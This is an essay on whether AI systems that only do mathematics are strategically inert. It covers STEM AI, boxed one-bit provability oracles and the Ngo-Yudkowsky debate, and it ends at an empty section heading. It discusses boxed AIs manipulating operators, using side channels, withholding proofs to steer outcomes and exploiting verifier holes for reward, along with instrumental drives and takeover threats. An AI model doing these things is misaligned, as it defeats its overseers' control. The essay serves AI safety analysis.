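# Are AI systems that do only mathematics strategically inert?

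## What is a mathematics-only AI system, and what would make it strategically inert?

A mathematics-only AI system learns only from mathematics such as theorems and proofs, works only on mathematical questions, and returns only mathematical results such as proofs, counterexamples or numbers. Such systems interest AI safety researchers because they seem to offer very capable AI without most of the danger. A theorem about prime numbers contains no money, weapons or passwords, so a system that deals only in such theorems would seem to have no way to gain power over people or to give one group power over another. Several proposals for safer AI rely on this idea, including Evan Hubinger's STEM AI, a model that would learn only abstract science, engineering or mathematics and would never learn to model humans.

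A system is strategically inert when neither its own conduct nor its results change who holds power over whom. An inert system can still produce a proof that settles a bet or wins its finder a prize, as long as no state, company, person or AI system gains new power over others. Some cases are borderline. A theorem that made one firm's software slightly faster would shift some market share, and people could argue about whether that counts. The cases that worry safety researchers are mostly larger, such as a system that escapes its operators' control or a result that lets whoever holds it read other people's encrypted traffic.

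### Formal proof and the programs that check it

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians read them and decide whether they hold. A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program, called a proof checker, can check every step. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, distinguishes between using a computer to help find a proof and using it to help verify a proof that somebody already has. Allen Newell and other AI pioneers first tried to make computers prove theorems in the 1950s, as Chen and Jiang recount in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). A program that searches for proofs can be clever and still have bugs, but people trust verification because it is mechanical.

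Most AI systems that write formal proofs today use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. A new proof can cite any of them.

Lean treats every statement as a type, meaning a kind of thing, in the way that "whole number" is a kind of thing. A proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains, is to check that the object really has the type that its author claims for it. A theorem from the Lean textbook, slightly condensed, shows this at the smallest scale. It states that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold:

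```
theorem and_commutative (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The first line is the statement. The second is the proof, a function that takes any proof h of "p and q", extracts the right half (a proof of q) and the left half (a proof of p), and joins them in that order. The result has the type "q and p", as the first line requires. If the halves were not swapped, it would have the type "p and q" and Lean would reject it, even though human readers wouldn't mind.

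The verdict comes from the kernel, a small program that only checks such objects. The rest of Lean is large, but it only produces objects for the kernel to check, so a bug there cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. The kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to doing so. They can export a proof from Lean and check it with software that shares no code with Lean. Versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

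When the kernel accepts a proof, this establishes only that the statement, exactly as written, follows from the axioms. The statement may still not say what its author meant. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration that used Lean, calls a correct and verified proof mathematically meaningless if the statement it proves contains a mistake. An exact statement of what a program, object or proof must satisfy is called a specification, and the kernel cannot tell a good specification from a bad one.

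### How a model learns to prove theorems

People and models almost always build proof objects with tactics rather than by hand. Tactics are short commands that transform the goals, the statements that remain to be proved. For the theorem above, the tactic `intro h` assumes "p and q", names that assumption `h`, and leaves the goal "q and p". The tactic `constructor` splits that goal into two, q and p. Then `exact h.right` proves q and `exact h.left` proves p, which completes the proof.

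In this sense a proof resembles a board game, in which the open goals are the position, the tactics are the moves, and Lean checks that each move is legal. Google DeepMind therefore based its prover AlphaProof on AlphaZero, its program for chess, shogi and Go. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a neural network of 3 billion parameters that takes the open goals and produces promising tactics and an estimate of how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries those tactics in Lean, gets the resulting goals, and spends most of its effort on the branches with the best estimates.

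Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits into independent parts, only the lowest-scoring part counts. In the little theorem, `intro` and `constructor` subtract one point each, and the two remaining goals take one tactic each. Only one of those last two tactics counts, so the proof scores −3, whereas a sum over all four tactics would give −4. The rule therefore rewards breaking a problem into independent parts.

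AlphaProof's network first learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical writing. It then learned to imitate some 300,000 proof steps that humans had written for Mathlib. For the main stage of training, a language model based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, translated roughly a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were poor, but this did no harm because the system could still try to prove or disprove an inaccurate statement. The system picked a statement, searched for a proof or a disproof, and used Lean to check the result. The network learned from the successes, and the improved network guided the next search. This stage took about 80,000 chip-days on TPUs, Google's AI processors.

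This is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is rewarded when a program confirms its answer. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that many provers are rewarded only for finishing a proof, which is a cruder score than AlphaProof's. In both cases, no person grades the work, and the score doesn't depend on whether a theorem is interesting, useful or dangerous.

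### Three kinds of system

"AI that does mathematics" can refer to at least three kinds of system, and a safety claim that is true of one can be false of another.

AlphaProof and NanoProof are specialised provers, systems that search over formal steps and do nothing else. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof at Charles University in Prague with a tiny fraction of AlphaProof's compute. They trained its network from scratch on 10 billion tokens of text related to mathematics and code, then on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and finally in a reward loop over about 97,000 formal statements. With 16 attempts at each problem, NanoProof proves 50.8% of the test set of MiniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate problems.

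A general language model working on mathematics differs from a mathematics-only system because it has learned from text of every sort and could as readily draft a contract. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry reached the score of a silver medallist. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), DeepMind instead used Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, for the 2025 problems because it wanted to test the mathematical ability of a system that does not specialise in mathematics, and the model solved five of the six for a gold-medal score. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof that a mathematician at Anthropic found using Claude, which is also a general model.

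In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, and a theorem-proving oracle answers only formally stated mathematical ones. *Relevant limited AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the most restrictive version, a one-bit oracle, which exists only as a proposal. A powerful system sits in a shielded box. Its operators give it a theorem, and it may output only a formal proof, which goes to a simple verifier whose exact code the system does not know. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, then discards the proof without anyone reading it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, also on LessWrong, outlines a less restrictive design that lets the answer itself out of the box, provided that it is a provably correct answer to a formally specified question.

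Only the specialised prover has a fair claim to be mathematics-only in the strict sense, though the two real examples fall slightly short. AlphaProof's network trained on code as well as mathematics, and a general model wrote its exercises. NanoProof's early training also included text about code. A general language model's training disqualifies it, however mathematical its task is. The one-bit oracle's tasks and outputs are mathematical by construction, but the design doesn't specify what system is in the box. It could be a small prover or a general superintelligence with views about the people confining it. The looser proposal is meant for a superintelligence of that kind, as its title indicates.

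Seed-Prover, which is built on a large language model, reportedly solves 99.6% of the problems on a benchmark where NanoProof solves about half. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small search-based provers could keep up if given the same amount of compute. For now, though, a builder who wants the strongest prover has good reason to start from a model that has learned a great deal besides Lean.

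### Two versions of the assumption

Writers on AI safety more often assume that such systems are inert than argue for it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) is a good example because it considers safety and mathematics together. Sarma and Hay distinguish a superintelligent oracle from a domain-specific oracle, a component that a larger AI system queries on one subject, and they treat computer algebra programs as primitive oracles for mathematics. They warn that a larger system might exploit flaws in such a component to manipulate its human user, but they write that flaws in a component on its own are "not inherently risky if used solely in their domain of applicability". Their claim about mathematics rests entirely on that clause, and they offer no argument for it.

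*Relevant limited AI* does give reasons, but only for the one-bit oracle, and it gives them as a complaint. If the verifier can't be hacked, the operators learn that a theorem is provable and nothing else about the proof. But nobody has described a plan for rescuing humanity from dangerous AI that would work if we could detect which theorems are provable. Humanity also lacks the coordination to build provability oracles and no other kind of AI. On this account, the restriction that probably makes the oracle safe also makes it unhelpful.

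The assumption that a mathematics-only system is strategically inert can mean that it has no strategic effect at all (the strong version) or only that it carries less risk than a general system would (the weak version). A single good counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version can be true despite dozens of them. Someone who believes the strong version could let anyone run such a system without supervision. The weak version is a reason to build a mathematics-only system before a general one, but the system would still need safeguards.

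The weak version is vague because "less than a general system" doesn't specify which general system. NanoProof is surely less dangerous than the best general models of 2026, but it is also much worse at mathematics, so the difference in danger may be due to its weakness rather than its confinement to mathematics. An informative comparison would pair a mathematics-only system with a general one of equal mathematical strength, but there may be no such pair at the top of the field.

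The strong version implies that anyone who hopes a mathematical AI would help humanity through the arrival of more dangerous systems is hoping for a system that is not inert. Such help would change who holds power over whom, if only by keeping power with humans.

### The five conditions

For a system to be inert because it does only mathematics, five things have to be true of it.

1. Closed knowledge: the system knows only mathematics. This could fail through the training data. Code comes with comments, file names and remarks about the machines it runs on, and collections of school problems mention wages, train timetables and elections. A system could pick up a fair amount about people from material that its builders had filed under mathematics.

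2. Confined ability: the system's skill stays in mathematics. This could fail if training on hard proofs builds skill at planning, at splitting large problems and at recovering from dead ends, since all of those are useful elsewhere. Lean blurs the line too. It is a full programming language, so a model that writes it fluently is already some way towards writing software.

3. Confined goals: the system pursues proofs and nothing beyond them. AlphaProof's solve rates on two collections of competition problems rose by more than 10 percentage points when Hubert and colleagues gave it 12 hours of chip time per problem instead of two minutes. A system that planned ahead to get theorems proved could therefore come to treat more chips as a means to that end. A tendency to seek something because it helps with almost any goal is an instrumental drive. The goal could also slip in a humbler way, because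 the reward depends on acceptance by a program and a program can have holes. Kripner and Straka came across invalid proofs that one of the interfaces to Lean accepted as valid, and they had to correct for this and verify every proof separately. Training that rewards acceptance would also reward the use of such a hole.

4. Harmless output: nobody comes to harm, or falls under the system's influence, by reading, storing or running what it produces. A Lean file can fail this test quite literally. Tactics and similar code can perform arbitrary actions when run, as Lean's developers warn in their reference manual, so a user who builds a hostile library without protection can lose control of the computer. If the system also explains its proofs in prose, the prose can persuade.

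5. Harmless use: people and other programs do not turn the results to strategic ends. This could fail even when the proof is sound and the system has behaved perfectly. A fast method for factoring large numbers is pure number theory, and it would let its owner break some of the most widely used encryption. The question itself may not be innocent either. Lean's textbook finds no sharp distinction between verifying a piece of mathematics and verifying that hardware or software meets its specification, so a question about a missile's guidance program can arrive in the form of a theorem.

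A system can fail one condition and still be inert. For example, a system that knew everything about its operators but pursued only proofs would have no use for that knowledge. Closed knowledge, confined ability and confined goals all restrain what the system itself does, so one can compensate when another fails. None of them can compensate for a failure of harmless use, which depends on whoever holds the results. Meeting all five conditions is also hard. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold only about 59% of the time. In reality the failures are probably linked, since broad training data would tend to widen both what a system knows and what it can do.

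Real and imagined systems differ greatly on the items in this list. NanoProof has little knowledge beyond mathematics and code, and nobody has reported it pursuing a goal. But its output is Lean code, which somebody has to run. Kripner and Straka have also released the data, the tools and the trained network, so they cannot control who uses it or for what.

A one-bit oracle with a general language model in the box fails closed knowledge and confined ability outright, and its goals are unknown. Although its output looks about as harmless as an output can be, its operators may ask as many questions as they like. Suppose they want a design, encoded as a string of 1,000 bits, that meets some specification. They ask whether it is provable that such a design exists with a 1 as its first bit. If the verifier returns 0, they ask the same about a design whose first bit is 0. Once they have the first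 bit, they move on to the next, keeping the bits they have fixed. After at most 2,000 questions they have the entire design, if the system in the box found the proofs. What they do with it is a matter of harmless use. But a 0 means only that no valid proof arrived, so if several designs meet the specification, a system that withheld some of its proofs could choose which one its operators build.

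## Who has proposed AI that does only mathematics, and what do they claim for it?

Most of the proposals come from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very powerful AI from harming humanity. Several of them started from the worry that an AI that understands people well can fool them. They wondered what a powerful AI could still do if it knew nothing about people, and proving theorems was an obvious candidate.

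### Systems without models of people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) argues for building AI systems without human models. They use the term for any part of a system that represents human preferences, thinking or behaviour, such as a predictor of whether people will approve of a plan. Most safety research at the time relied on human models, since a system can hardly learn what people want without one.

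Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. The operators first audit it by running it on invented cities and studying its designs, which come with supporting arguments and figures. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to the operators probably looks good because it is good. A system that has learned what people approve of can also pass by producing designs that appeal to the operators, so the audit reveals less. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

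Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good and that the auditors pass every good one. If they also pass 5% of the bad ones, about 95% of the designs that pass are good. If the system has learned what impresses auditors, and equally careful auditors now pass 90% of its bad designs, only about 53% of the designs that pass are good.

The problem remains even if the system knows nothing about people. Operators who keep rejecting designs they find flawed and adjusting the system will tend to end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. But this happens only when somebody audits and adjusts the system, whereas a system that models people can tailor everything it produces to them.

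Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. If a mistake leaves a system pursuing some objective without limit, they would rather the objective were abstract, like puzzle solving, than closely tied to human preferences. A flipped sign makes a puzzle-solving AI avoid solving puzzles, but it could make an AI built around human preferences work against everything people care about. Hacking, concealment and manipulation are also easier for a system with a good psychological model of its operators.

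Part of this argument is redundant for a theorem prover. Lean's kernel checks proofs mechanically, so even a perfect understanding of people would not help a prover influence the result. Ignorance of people helps where a person still has to judge something, such as whether a formal statement says what its author meant, or whether to give the system an internet connection. The argument therefore supports closed knowledge as a safeguard, in the comparative sense that a system that doesn't model people should be less able to deceive them than an equally capable one that does.

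Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their arguments as decisive. One difficulty they list is how a superhuman theorem prover would lead to a better future, since access to a powerful system that doesn't encode people's values would not obviously lead to a future that realises them. They also doubt that anyone can keep all information about people out of such a system, because even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it.

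### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan. Developers train a model only on abstract science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a neural network computes) to ensure that its computations concern only those subjects. He assesses this plan, like the other ten, on four criteria.

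Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably fails at outer alignment, meaning that we would not like a model that pursued its training objective. In the limit, he expects the best STEM problem-solvers to be malign, because they would acquire instrumental drives that bring them into conflict with humans. The plan can still work, but only if something prevents the model from becoming that sort of optimiser.

That is a matter of inner alignment, the question of whether training produces a model that tries to do what its builders trained it to do. The sandbox is supposed to help here, but Hubinger points out that a model that considers only STEM problems could create another model that considers other things. For example, a system with no information about people might solve a statistics problem by writing a learning program, and that program would learn about people if somebody ran it on their emails.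 He suggests that the builders could either try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or allow such searches but ensure that they are myopic, meaning that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard and ignores the consequences. He hopes that either would be easier without models of humans, since a model that represents agents may become more like an agent itself.

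A plan is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing that lead. In 2020, Hubinger left open whether this plan meets that standard. Provers built on general language models have since succeeded, which suggests that a team that followed the plan and kept human writing out of its training data would fall behind.

Performance competitiveness means that the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. Hubinger calls this one of the biggest sticking points, though he adds that protein folding or nanotechnology could bring greater economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. Those gains would come from science and engineering, so a system that does only mathematics would lack most of the benefits he cites to make up for narrowness.

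Hubinger, whose proposal is the best known of this kind, expects those benefits to have large strategic effects. They could give the system's owners a decisive advantage over everyone else, which they might use to align other kinds of AI. But he writes that STEM AI, unlike every other plan in his overview, can't do alignment work at all. It could therefore produce technology that makes dangerous AI much easier to build without improving our understanding of how to control it.

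### Mathematical parts in larger systems

Sarma and Hay have a more modest role in mind. They remark that flaws in a mathematical oracle are not inherently risky if people use it only in its own domain. But most of their paper is about oracles that are parts of larger systems, and they do see danger in that use.

Their examples come from computer algebra programs, which manipulate formulas. One such program gives xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1) as the integral of xⁿ. This is right for every n except −1, where the formula divides by zero and the true answer is the logarithm of x. The program also gives x = 1 as the solution to an equation that is undefined at that point, because it simplifies a fraction before looking for solutions. Such an error might only waste a student's time, but a superintelligent AI that used the program as a component could exploit it, for instance by steering a calculation through the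 faulty case and showing its user a false result from a trusted tool.

Their remedy is to connect computer algebra to theorem provers. In the strictest version, the prover proves every simplification before anyone relies on it, which leaves the larger system fewer loopholes to exploit. They want mathematical oracles to be correct enough to use safely inside an AI that nobody fully trusts.

### An oracle that might be safe

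Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue, partly in note form, that arrives at the one-bit oracle by ruling out alternatives. The title refers to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual axioms of mathematics.

Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob, who speaks for Yudkowsky's side, replies that its safety depends on how well its builders can give it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, and that this goal is hard to state exactly. He adds that an AI that could act in the world might protect humanity from hostile AIs that come later. If an AI that only answers questions can't provide that protection, he argues, a tiny gain in safety isn't worth the loss.

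Alice adds restrictions, and Bob finds a flaw in each. She seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and he points out that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. He answers that it can manipulate the person who reads its answers. If she hides the existence of humans from it, it may deduce a great deal from its own code. If she allows it only a few bits of output, the timing of the answer can carry more information, so she controls the timing too. She would use those few bits to learn which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. Bob says that a system with the wrong goals could use even this choice to steer the future towards a hostile AI.

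Alice's last design is the one-bit oracle, with theorems chosen in advance and thermite to destroy the verifier after each answer. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. If MIRI had always had the box, he says, certain fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by only a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up theorems. Alice then wants an oracle that also suggests theorems. Bob fears that such an oracle could slip some trick into the design of future AI that would let it take over.

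Bob's verdict is about saving the world, and the box could still have strategic uses. Suppose the system inside can factor the 2,048-bit numbers that protect much of the world's encrypted traffic. Its operators could extract the smaller factor one bit at a time, as they could a design. After about a thousand questions, and as many verifiers if they still use the thermite, they would have the whole factor and could check it by multiplication. Each question has only one correct answer, so the system couldn't influence the operators by choosing among correct answers, only by refusing to answer. So although this design comes closest to making the output harmless, it would do nothing to prevent operators from using that output to cause harm.

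Bob's estimate of a week or a month also looks too low today. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) collects open problems for mathematicians who want to help, and some are stated precisely enough to give to a prover. One starts from a theorem about the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yudkowsky proved with five co-authors. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it.

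Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can itself prove that if φ is provable, then φ is true. Löb's theorem states that whenever Peano Arithmetic proves an implication of this form, it also proves φ. A proof of φ therefore exists, so both programs cooperate.

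FairBot as described may search forever, so a practical version gives up on proofs longer than some length k. Two copies cooperate once k is large enough, and Levine lists finding that threshold for a specific proof system as an open problem. Operators of the one-bit oracle could look for the threshold by asking whether it is provable that the copies cooperate at every k above 500,000, then above 250,000 if the answer is 1 or above 750,000 if it is 0. If the threshold is below a million, about 20 questions would find the smallest one that the system in the box can prove.

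FairBot's theory doesn't involve humans either, so Hubinger was probably too pessimistic when he wrote that STEM AI could do no alignment work. But Bob is still partly right. Much of what Levine asks for is definitions, such as what it means for an AI to have a goal, and a prover can't start until someone has written them. An exact threshold for FairBot also wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

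The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude in 2026 has turned Bob's question into something like an experiment. The most visible early effect was on opinions about AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving and that models will soon automate AI research, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. His inference rests on the problem's difficulty, not on anything about prime numbers. A single 1 from a sealed box would have supported part of the same inference, because governments and rival companies would have learned from it what the system inside could do, even if the proof stayed secret.

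### The search for a use

Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" to mean something that would put humanity in a much better position to survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. The LessWrong post *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him as saying that he would switch to mathematical AI at once if a machine-readable proof could save the world, because a superhuman prover without goals of its own might be much easier to build. The post then looks for a way that such a proof could save the world.

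Its plan is to use the system to earn about $100 billion in fields such as finance, computer science and materials science, and to spend the money on an international surveillance organisation that watches for dangerous AI research. The post puts the annual budgets of the US intelligence agencies NSA and CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so a private rival looks affordable. The organisation would persuade researchers to stop and would support international bans. It would also have the mathematical AI, whose "first and most obvious use" would be to attack the most widely used forms of cryptography. The system might also find unknown security holes in software that had been formally described.

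One commenter objected that these are two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it, and that the money would more likely come from a billionaire or a government. The post's author agreed. Another commenter warned that anyone with an oracle worth $100 billion should expect thieves. The author replied that a shielded room with no internet connection would stop most of them, but perhaps not a state. The plan requires a mathematical AI to make its owners rich and let them read other people's messages, and neither commenter questioned whether it could.

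*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* imagines an oracle that is easier to use because it accepts problems stated about as rigorously as those in an olympiad paper. It translates the problem into formal language, proves it and summarises the proof in prose. It can also find an object with a given property. The post lists twenty uses, including encryption that quantum computers can't break and a proof or disproof of the existence of God.

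Commenters replied that most of the listed uses don't translate into formal statements. One pointed out that people had spent years trying to specify an AI that does nothing but make diamond, and that a system able to write the specification would be more than a theorem prover. Another noted that theorem provers usually need input that is already formal. The list's author insisted that some of the uses were practical with systems that people will build before the singularity, but estimated that there were only two or three.

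Even an exact request can go wrong. One item is a request for the trading algorithm with the highest returns on past market data. This is easy to formalise, but a program that had memorised which shares rose on which days would satisfy it perfectly and be useless for future trading.

Most attempts to make a prover useful weaken one of the five conditions. An oracle that turns informal questions into formal ones has to know what people mean, so its knowledge is no longer closed. If it suggests theorems or designs, it can influence the people who adopt them, and its output is no longer clearly harmless. If its owners use it to make money or break codes, they deliberately violate the condition of harmless use. A prover that accepts only formal questions and returns only proofs avoids the first two problems, but people then have to write the specifications, which is most of the work in AI safety.

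The trade-off is much milder for ordinary usefulness. Alice's oracle might advance pure mathematics by two hundred years and, if nobody found an application, delight mathematicians without changing the balance of power. No compromise is possible for pivotal acts, because a system that enables one is by definition not inert.

### What a company that sells a prover claims

Harmonic, founded by Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev of the trading firm Robinhood, offers a prover called Aristotle. When it announced its work in 2024, Harmonic promised a system that "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations", the confident false statements that language models make. A year later it described Aristotle as free of hallucinations by design. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* quotes an interview in which Achim limited the guarantee to quantitative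 reasoning.

These claims are about correctness. The 2024 announcement mentions safety, but Achim means the safety of aerospace products, cars and medical devices, where he expects the technology to matter. The closest thing to a claim about AI safety is in The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an interview with Tenev and Achim that covers how verifiable reasoning could make future superintelligent systems safer. That benefit would come from checking a system's output, which doesn't require the system to do only mathematics.

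The guarantee was incomplete in 2024, too. The announcement gives Aristotle's success rate on the validation problems of the MiniF2F benchmark as 83% with help from computer algebra. The rate was 63% when Aristotle had to write the whole proof in Lean. Harmonic explains in its launch post that outside computer algebra programs could solve simple subproblems "in a trusted way". The higher figure therefore depended partly on the kind of software whose errors Sarma and Hay describe.

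Harmonic's stated ambitions are hard to reconcile with inertness. *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* gives the company's mission as tackling "the world's most critical problems". Its product, Aristotle, has also spread beyond pure mathematics. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026), which verifies a method for multiplying large numbers, describes Aristotle as a tool that fills in the missing proofs in a Lean file and leaves the rest of the file alone. In October 2026 the company announced that Aristotle could verify software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said that Aristotle recreated some of the software that controls its reactor in four hours,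 from a single research paper and a 254-word prompt. Investors had valued Harmonic at $1.45 billion a year earlier, and they presumably hope it will find customers outside mathematics.

### Who believes the strong version?

None of these people defends the strong version of the assumption, that a mathematics-only system has no strategic effect at all. Alice comes close, but Yudkowsky invented her so that he could correct her. Among real people, Sarma and Hay come closest, but their remark covers only the flaws of an oracle that nobody uses outside its domain. Yudkowsky allows that one sealed apparatus might be safe, but he credits the apparatus itself and doesn't extend the claim to provers in general.

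Kumar and Garrabrant hold the weak version, that such systems carry less risk than general ones, and apply it to any system that doesn't model people, whether or not it does mathematics. Hubinger holds it with more doubt, since he expects the most capable STEM systems to become malign unless something prevents it. Both proposals concern what a system might do on its own. As for what people might do with the results, Kumar and Garrabrant say they see no obvious way for a superhuman prover to lead to a good future, and Hubinger says STEM AI could leave the world more vulnerable.

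## Does solving hard open problems take general problem-solving ability?

The usual reason for doubting that a strong mathematical AI would stay confined to mathematics is that human mathematicians seem to work with the same faculties they use for everything else. Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Proving hard theorems takes subgoals, abstraction, analogy and long plans.
2. These are general skills, which work on other subjects too.
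3. So a system that proves hard theorems has general skills.
4. A system that has general skills can use them outside mathematics.
5. So a system that proves hard theorems can do a great deal outside mathematics.

If the argument is sound, confined ability fails for every prover strong enough to matter.

The fourth step is easy to overlook because it is nearly always true of people. A mathematician who can break a proof into forty lemmas also knows about money, locks and office politics, so she could plan a fraud. A system trained only on mathematics might have the same skill without knowing that there are people it could defraud. Knowledge limited to mathematics could therefore leave a general skill unused without removing it. Anyone who later gave the system some manuals and a company's files would supply the missing knowledge, and might then have a capable planner.

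The second step is also open to doubt, because subgoals in Lean are unusually clear-cut. Each one is an exact statement, the kernel checks whether a proof meets it, and nobody is trying to stop the prover. Someone planning a hostile takeover has rivals who react and facts she can't check, and she may find out late that she was pursuing the wrong subgoal. So a system could be very good at planning proofs without being able to plan a takeover.

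### Yudkowsky on both sides

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated this question with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a text conversation hosted by MIRI. Ngo suspected that an AI trained only to prove theorems could get far beyond human level without having any goals about the outside world. He cited GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could do various reasoning tasks but didn't behave much like an agent.

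Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's estimate had a predictable bias, because people who don't know what theorem proving involves will imagine that it is more separate from other abilities than it is. Humans, he said, prove theorems by reusing the reasoning that lets them make handaxes and deal with each other. He thought anyone who understood how they do this would find it more plausible that skill at proving theorems could generalise to making handaxes and manipulating people. He compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Training only on red cars won't produce such a system, because what it learns will also work for blue ones.

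The analogy supports the second step of the argument better than the fourth. Someone who drives a red car needs no new knowledge to drive a blue one, because the pedals are the same, but a number theorist would need a lot of new knowledge to manipulate people.

Ngo answered that there is also a bias in the other direction, since people who don't know how several abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas that serve them, would be much more likely to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

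The human case is also weaker evidence than it seems that hard open problems require general problem-solving ability. Evolution never selected people for theorem proving, so the abilities they use for it had to come from other parts of life, even if a purpose-built prover would need none of them.

Yudkowsky then conceded much of Ngo's point. He took the ABC conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum, as an example of a theorem only slightly out of human reach. A "shallow mind" might prove it by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns from self-play. It would never abstract mathematics as deeply as people do, but a wide memory and a deep search might make up for that. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out.

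He did expect theorem proving to involve subgoals. "Human math is very much about goals," he wrote, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Even a prover built around something like GPT-3 would need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct the search. But that framework might be powerful enough without being reflective, so he thought a superhuman prover without goals of its own might be easier to build. AlphaProof, which DeepMind tried on olympiad problems three years later, fits this description closely.

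So Yudkowsky doubted that the first step holds for all possible provers. He still thought that once the obvious successors to current methods were superhuman enough at almost any task, they would be extremely liable to generalise to taking over the world, though probably more slowly if the task was theorem proving. He thought an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. Ngo had in mind a system that understands mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understands nothing else.

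### The precedent of chess

People have made the same argument about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat every human player would have general intelligence, and might well say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it could do nothing but play chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its programmers had tuned with help from grandmasters.

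Hofstadter's guess was reasonable at the time. Strong human players do set subgoals, make plans and see analogies with earlier games, so the chess version of the first step was true of every strong player he could have watched. Deep Blue reached the same strength without most of these abilities.

Exhaustive search is much harder in mathematics than in chess. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so there are about 1.8 billion ways to play the next six, and Deep Blue could have checked them all in nine seconds. A prover has no fixed list of moves, because it can introduce a new definition, or any statement as a lemma, at any point. Even with only ten sensible options at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 steps.

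Something therefore has to pick out the promising steps. In AlphaProof, a fairly small network did this well enough to solve many olympiad problems, but research problems may require judgement that no specialised network can learn.

General models did better at the 2025 olympiad than AlphaProof had in 2024, when its success made it seem that specialised systems would lead in mathematics, as they do in chess. Like Gemini Deep Think, an experimental model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems, for 35 of 42 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and that the same reinforcement learning system had produced ChatGPT agent and a program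 that narrowly lost to a human in a programming contest.

The best chess programs are still specialised, but in mathematics specialised systems lost their lead almost immediately. Every major result of 2026 discussed below came from a general model or from a company that builds general models.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

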